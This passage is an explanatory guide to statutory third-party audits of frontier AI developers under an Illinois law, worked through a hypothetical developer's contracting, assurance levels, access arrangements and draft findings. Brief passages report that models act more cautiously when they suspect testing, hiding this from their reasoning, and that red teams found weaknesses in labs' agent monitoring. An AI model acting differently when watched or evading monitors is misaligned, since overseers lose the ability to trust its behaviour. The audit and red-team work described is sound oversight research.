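The ratings date from May 2025, and accounting firms have had time to hire since then. The Korea Times expects them to find the technical staff but to have more trouble fitting those people into an audit method. Its claim that the Act forbids the research relationships many evaluators have with developers seems too strong, because the ban covers financial interests, and a joint paper or early access to a model probably isn't one. An evaluator that tested Heron would still have to judge its own work, so Fennimore should rule it out.

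A developer can cover the gaps by hiring both an accounting firm and an evaluator, whether separately, as a consortium, or with one subcontracting to the other. Subcontracting suits Illinois best because the lead auditor has to sign the report, which makes one firm clearly responsible for all of it. The lead might merely sign off on the subcontractor's work, so Fennimore asks each bidder which conclusions the lead could defend without the subcontractor present.

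Fennimore receives three bids in autumn 2027. An accounting firm offers ten auditors, none of whom has read a model's test logs. An evaluator offers excellent testers but has never given an opinion on internal controls. Fennimore chooses the third bidder, another accounting firm, which brings two staff from an evaluator and a biosecurity specialist as subcontractors. Fennimore had already excluded the firms that ran its mock audit and work for its internal audit team.

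### Who offers these audits in late 2026

No organisation appears to have carried out an audit like the one Illinois requires. METR has come closest among evaluators. It has published reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and a pilot study of four developers. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so it has money to grow, but it has not said that it will take on statutory audits.

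Accounting firms already do the most similar audits required by law, the yearly audits of large online platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act. BDO audited the social network X, and its *Independent Service Auditor's Report* (2025) has an appendix of documents attesting that BDO meets the law's requirements for auditors. Illinois doesn't require such an appendix, but Fennimore asks its auditor for one because it would otherwise have to defend the auditor's competence itself.

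### The four AI Assurance Levels

The contract also has to specify how deep the audit goes. Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ in time, access and how much the auditor accepts without checking.

| Level | Time | Access | What the auditor can detect | What the auditor can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Use of several versions of a model, with safeguards on and off; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in policies | Differences between documents and practice; hidden training runs |
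| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some access to the model's inner workings; samples of training and test logs; decision records; interviews in several departments | Sloppy practice; selective reporting of good results; broken promises in the areas sampled | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models; detailed compute accounting; authority to look anywhere | Most concealment, including large undisclosed runs | Collusion, or deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
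| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced visits and several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

Their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for higher levels. In January 2026 they thought AAL-1 was already achievable and expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-year. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if large investments began soon.

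Brundage and colleagues recommend at least AAL-1 for all frontier AI, with the leading developers moving up to AAL-2 soon. For example, the leading group could be companies that produced a system within the past year that was no more than three months behind the best. Fennimore probably isn't one of them, so AAL-1 would meet this recommendation.

AAL-2 still seems the right level under Illinois law, because the auditor has to say whether the company followed its framework. At AAL-1, auditors take most of the company's statements at face value and can't tell whether practice matches the documents. The Act gives the auditor a right to materials but doesn't mention staff or systems, so Fennimore grants access to both in the contract.

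A developer would be unwise to skip the first audit to save money. An AAL-2 audit might cost $1 million, the same as the maximum Illinois penalty for a first violation, but the Attorney General would notice the missing report and a second violation can cost $3 million.

The names of the levels can mislead, because accountants recognise only limited and reasonable assurance, not "moderate". Fennimore's contract therefore uses both sets of terms. It provides for AAL-2 access, reasonable assurance on whether each promised test was run before release, and limited assurance on whether the list of training runs is complete.

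### What outside reviewers have done so far

Homewood and colleagues noted in 2025 that Anthropic and G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, had committed to outside reviews of compliance with their own frameworks. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic promises a review roughly every year, covering the main procedural commitments, "not substantive outcomes". Anthropic doesn't appear to have published a result, so the public still has no example of an outsider checking a frontier developer against its own framework.

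METR's reviews of Anthropic assess whether the company's evidence supports its conclusions about risk. That is a different purpose, but the reviews still show how an engagement runs. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that there was very little risk of its Claude Opus 4.6 model causing a catastrophe by automating research. Because the model had reached the top of most relevant tests, the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

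Anthropic gave METR non-public material that included the survey questions, an internal review and details of how it had followed up on answers. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that the lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who thought the chance was 1% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was 45%. Five of the 16 participants first gave a different answer, and Anthropic went back to them for clarification. One of them never answered the question directly, yet Anthropic wrote that no participant believed the model met the threshold.

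METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests and on the lack of public reports of the model automating research in a key field, and said that Anthropic's evidence was not enough to establish this conclusion. A pass-or-fail report would have left out that objection. The survey also shows why it is useful to keep raw answers, since METR could find the miscounted reply only because Anthropic could identify who had given each answer.

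The review took nine weeks, from 6 March to 8 May, and covered one section of one report. Later reviews weren't much faster. Anthropic's next risk report described its position as of 15 July 2026, and thezvi (2026) noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust that helps oversee the company had not used its power to request an outside review. METR published reviews of two sections on 20 October and 5 November, 97 and 113 days after 15 July.

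METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a broader pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which assessed the risk that AI agents inside the companies might act against their developers. METR tested internal models, could read their written reasoning, and gave each company a private report. The companies approved which confidential evidence METR could disclose, but had no editorial control. Four direct competitors gave the same outsider access, which weakens the argument that trade secrets make such assessments impossible.

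### Terms of the engagement

Fennimore's contract for 2028 settles these points before any work starts:

- **Period:** the auditor tests compliance with the framework from 1 January to 30 June 2028, since the framework duty doesn't exist earlier. Records from late 2027 only help to show that the controls were already working.
- **Scope:** the auditor chooses the methods and samples, and may follow a problem into areas the plan didn't mention.
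- **Fee:** Fennimore pays in stages, whatever the findings, and pays for extra work if the auditor widens the scope.
- **Dismissal:** only the board can end the contract, with the independent director's agreement, and the company publishes the reason.
- **Publication:** Fennimore can propose redactions but can't veto the report.

In the spring, Anthropic had a general right to veto METR's review, though METR published it without redactions. In its July policy, Anthropic promises outside reviewers of its risk reports that they may publish anything, including concerns about how the company behaved during the review, except confidential information.

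The same policy bars the reviewing organisation, the individual reviewers and anyone above them in the reporting line from having a financial interest in Anthropic. These individuals also may not have family, romantic or household ties to anyone at the company. Fennimore copies this rule and has every team member sign it, including subcontractors. Brundage and colleagues would let specialists who hold shares in a developer take part if they disclose the shares and don't lead the audit. That looks risky under Illinois law, because the Act bans financial interests between auditor and developer and doesn't obviously exempt subcontractors.

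The auditor's security also needs checking. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen an access key for public models and later probed its public-facing systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. An auditor that holds several developers' secrets is a likely target, so Fennimore asks what the auditor will store, where, and who can open it.

### Giving access without losing control of it

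The auditor begins with an evidence request list. Each line names a record, the commitment it relates to, the person at Fennimore who will supply it and a date. One liaison officer tracks the list, and staff learn at an opening meeting what the auditor wants and why. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks answering a broad request by handing over everything is as useless as handing over nothing. "These auditors need access to people, primarily," he told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Scientific American, September 2026).

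**Review rooms.** Auditors read the most sensitive records at Fennimore's office, on machines that log every file they open and have no outside connection. Illinois lets the developer restrict copying and notes, but if a developer banned notes entirely, the auditor couldn't support a conclusion and nobody could later check the work. Fennimore lets auditors write notes freely on the room's machines and stores the notes there, encrypted. The auditor holds the key and a hash of the files, so Fennimore can't read the notes or change them undetected.

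**Interviews.** Staff may hold back because they fear retaliation, expect nothing to change, or worry about breaking a confidentiality agreement. Homewood and colleagues also cite research in which groups behaved more dishonestly when they shared a reward, as staff who own shares do when the share price rises. Fennimore tells staff in writing that their agreements don't stop them answering the auditor. The auditor picks the people to interview and doesn't tell managers who said what.

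**Model weights.** The auditor rarely needs a copy of the weights. It watches staff calculate the hash of the released checkpoint, then tests the model on Fennimore's machines with the safeguards on and off. Researchers are developing stronger methods that hide the tests from the developer and prevent the tester from taking the model. OpenMined, a nonprofit, has tried one on protected chips with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, but only with small systems not in production use.

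**Dangerous test content.** The auditor's biosecurity specialist reads the dangerous answers from earlier tests, and the rest of the team sees only the scores. The auditor's questions must be kept from Fennimore, because a developer that kept them could train the next model to do well on them. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to view, keep or train on such material without consent. They also suggest hiding marked text in the questions so that auditors can later tell whether a model was trained on them. Fennimore normally logs everything, which would conflict with that promise, so it encrypts the logs of the auditor's sessions with a key that only the auditor has.

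### When the developer refuses access

Suppose the head of security won't show the auditor the log of who copied unreleased weights, because a thief could use it to find the copies. Under the framework, two people must approve each copy, so the auditor can't simply drop the request.

A compromise is often possible. One vetted auditor could read the log in the review room. Alternatively, the auditor could check a short program that matches every copy to its two approvals and reports only the number of copies and the exceptions. The auditor could then pick ten copies to inspect in full. An AI system could also summarise the log, but the summary would be weaker evidence if Fennimore runs the system.

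If the company still refuses, the auditor's report should state what the auditor asked for and when, the company's reason for refusing, and which commitments remain untested. The missing weight log affects one commitment, so the auditor would probably give a qualified opinion, which finds everything sound "except for" that commitment. Refusing to provide the job scheduler's history would be far worse, because without it the auditor can't tell whether the list of models is complete and might have to disclaim any opinion.

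When a company refuses access without adequate justification, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an adverse inference, which means counting the missing evidence against the company. This would discourage refusals by companies with bad records, which might prefer an inconclusive audit to a finding of breach. It would be unfair to a company that legally can't share something, so they also want a way to arbitrate disputes.

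Illinois law requires the developer to hand over all materials reasonably necessary for the audit. A refusal may itself be a breach, and the Attorney General would learn of it from the published report. Fennimore adopts the test Anthropic uses for its reviewers, under which the company withholds material only to obey the law or protect its legal rights, not just because the material is sensitive. A supplier's refusal would also leave a gap in the evidence, so Fennimore gets its cloud provider's and contractors' consent before the audit begins.

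### Draft findings and the company's reply

On 1 September 2028 the auditor sends Fennimore a draft with one serious finding. In April, staff gave Heron Code permission to change software that customers use and assessed the risk 18 days later, although the framework requires the assessment first.

Fennimore has two weeks to reply, and its reply separates factual corrections, disagreements with the auditor's judgement, and fixes. It corrects the delay from 18 days to 11, because the auditor counted from the date of the request but the access log shows that the permission took effect a week later. It argues that the deviation wasn't material, since nothing went wrong. It also reports that Fennimore's software now withholds new permissions until an assessment exists.

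The auditor checks the log and corrects the number. It still calls the deviation material, because risk has to be assessed before anyone knows whether something will go wrong, and it prints Fennimore's disagreement beside the finding. The report also records the repair, but the finding about April remains. The final opinion is that Fennimore substantially complied, with one material deviation.

METR handled a similar exchange by publishing two versions of its May review. The first, which METR recommended, judged Anthropic's report as it stood. The second took account of corrections that Anthropic was expected to make, and dropped one significant issue and one minor one. Readers could see what the company's response had changed. Fennimore keeps the draft, its reply and the final report together for the same reason.

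The signed report arrives on 29 September, and Fennimore must publish it by 29 October. That is tight if lawyers start on redactions only then, so they mark up the draft in the first half of September. An early METR (2025) review found Anthropic's redactions justified on balance, and the four-company report states that, except where it says otherwise, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. Fennimore asks its auditor for a similar statement and for confirmation that the public summary is fair. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, told Krywko that redactions are "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". An auditor's statement won't remove the politics, but it would make it hard for a company to use redactions to hide a bad result.

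### The audited company pays the auditor

Even when the fee doesn't depend on the findings, an auditor may be lenient to win next year's contract, since a developer that dislikes a report can hire a more lenient auditor. But auditors also have a reason to protect their reputations, because a developer gains little from the approval of an auditor nobody trusts. Homewood and colleagues mention both incentives, and it is unclear from the evidence which is stronger.

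KPMG (2026), itself an accounting firm, found that positive opinions in the EU's platform audits rose from 72% to 79% between the first and second years, while negative ones fell from 11% to 6%. Platforms may have fixed their problems or auditors may have become more lenient, and the percentages alone don't show which.

Financial auditors often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides more than 10% or 15% of the firm's fees. A $1 million AI audit would exceed 10% at any firm that earns less than $10 million a year. A specialist evaluator with a few developers as clients might depend on that fee, but a large accounting firm would not, which is another argument for letting the accounting firm lead.

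Brundage and colleagues want someone other than the audited company to pay for audits at AAL-3, and hoped for progress on alternatives by the end of 2026. A state could, for example, charge every covered developer a levy and assign the auditors itself. That seems practical to me because there are so few developers to cover, but the state would need an agency that can tell a good auditor from a bad one. Until then, a developer can sign a three-year contract with its auditor, so that one unfavorable report doesn't put the auditor's next fee at risk.

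Social ties, like money, can threaten an auditor's independence. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with access like that of the companies' own risk teams and the right to publish. Edwards called this "an absolute recipe for cultural capture", and Chiodo expects auditors who join the Friday drinks to find it hard to criticise their new friends. But Chiodo also wants auditors to have access to people, which makes some closeness unavoidable. Rotating the auditors on site, and having someone who never worked there sign the report, would reduce the risk to independence.

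### Too few auditors, and methods that lag behind

Chiodo argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, since people can't audit work they don't understand. Few people have the necessary skills, and many of them work for developers or own shares in them. Brundage and colleagues propose tiered accreditation, extra training for academic researchers, and a body that inspects auditors and can revoke their credentials. They would also protect auditors who act in good faith from lawsuits, while ensuring that victims of an AI accident still have someone to sue.

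The Korea Times finds hope in two precedents. Underwriters Laboratories began testing electrical products in Chicago in 1894, and securities laws built up the accounting profession in the 1930s. By its account, people first learn to measure a new technology, and then a profession forms around the measurement. Illinois has required the audit before the measurement methods are settled, so the first reports will probably be uneven. Demand for auditors will also arrive all at once in January 2028, which is a good reason to sign one in 2027.

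Models are hard to measure partly because they react to the person testing them. The nonprofit lab Transluce reported in August 2026 that models behave differently depending on whom they think they are talking to. The effects were small on average, but the models gave more cautious answers to AI lab employees. Older models sometimes revealed this in their written reasoning, but newer ones no longer do. Chiodo proposes sampling models when they don't think anyone is looking. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, replies that such samples don't help anyone anticipate new problems.

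Both methods cost little, so Fennimore's auditor uses both and runs some of its tests through accounts that look like those of ordinary customers. It can also test the safeguards instead of the model. METR staff spent three weeks trying to defeat Anthropic's internal monitoring of its agents, and a later team, which included a researcher from Redwood Research, spent three weeks on OpenAI's. Both teams found new weaknesses.

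Better testing methods matter less for a compliance audit than for a judgement of safety, because a later test can't change whether Fennimore ran the promised biology test before releasing Egret in 2027. The auditor's report gives the checkpoint, settings and safeguards used for each test score, so that readers can tell when the score no longer applies.
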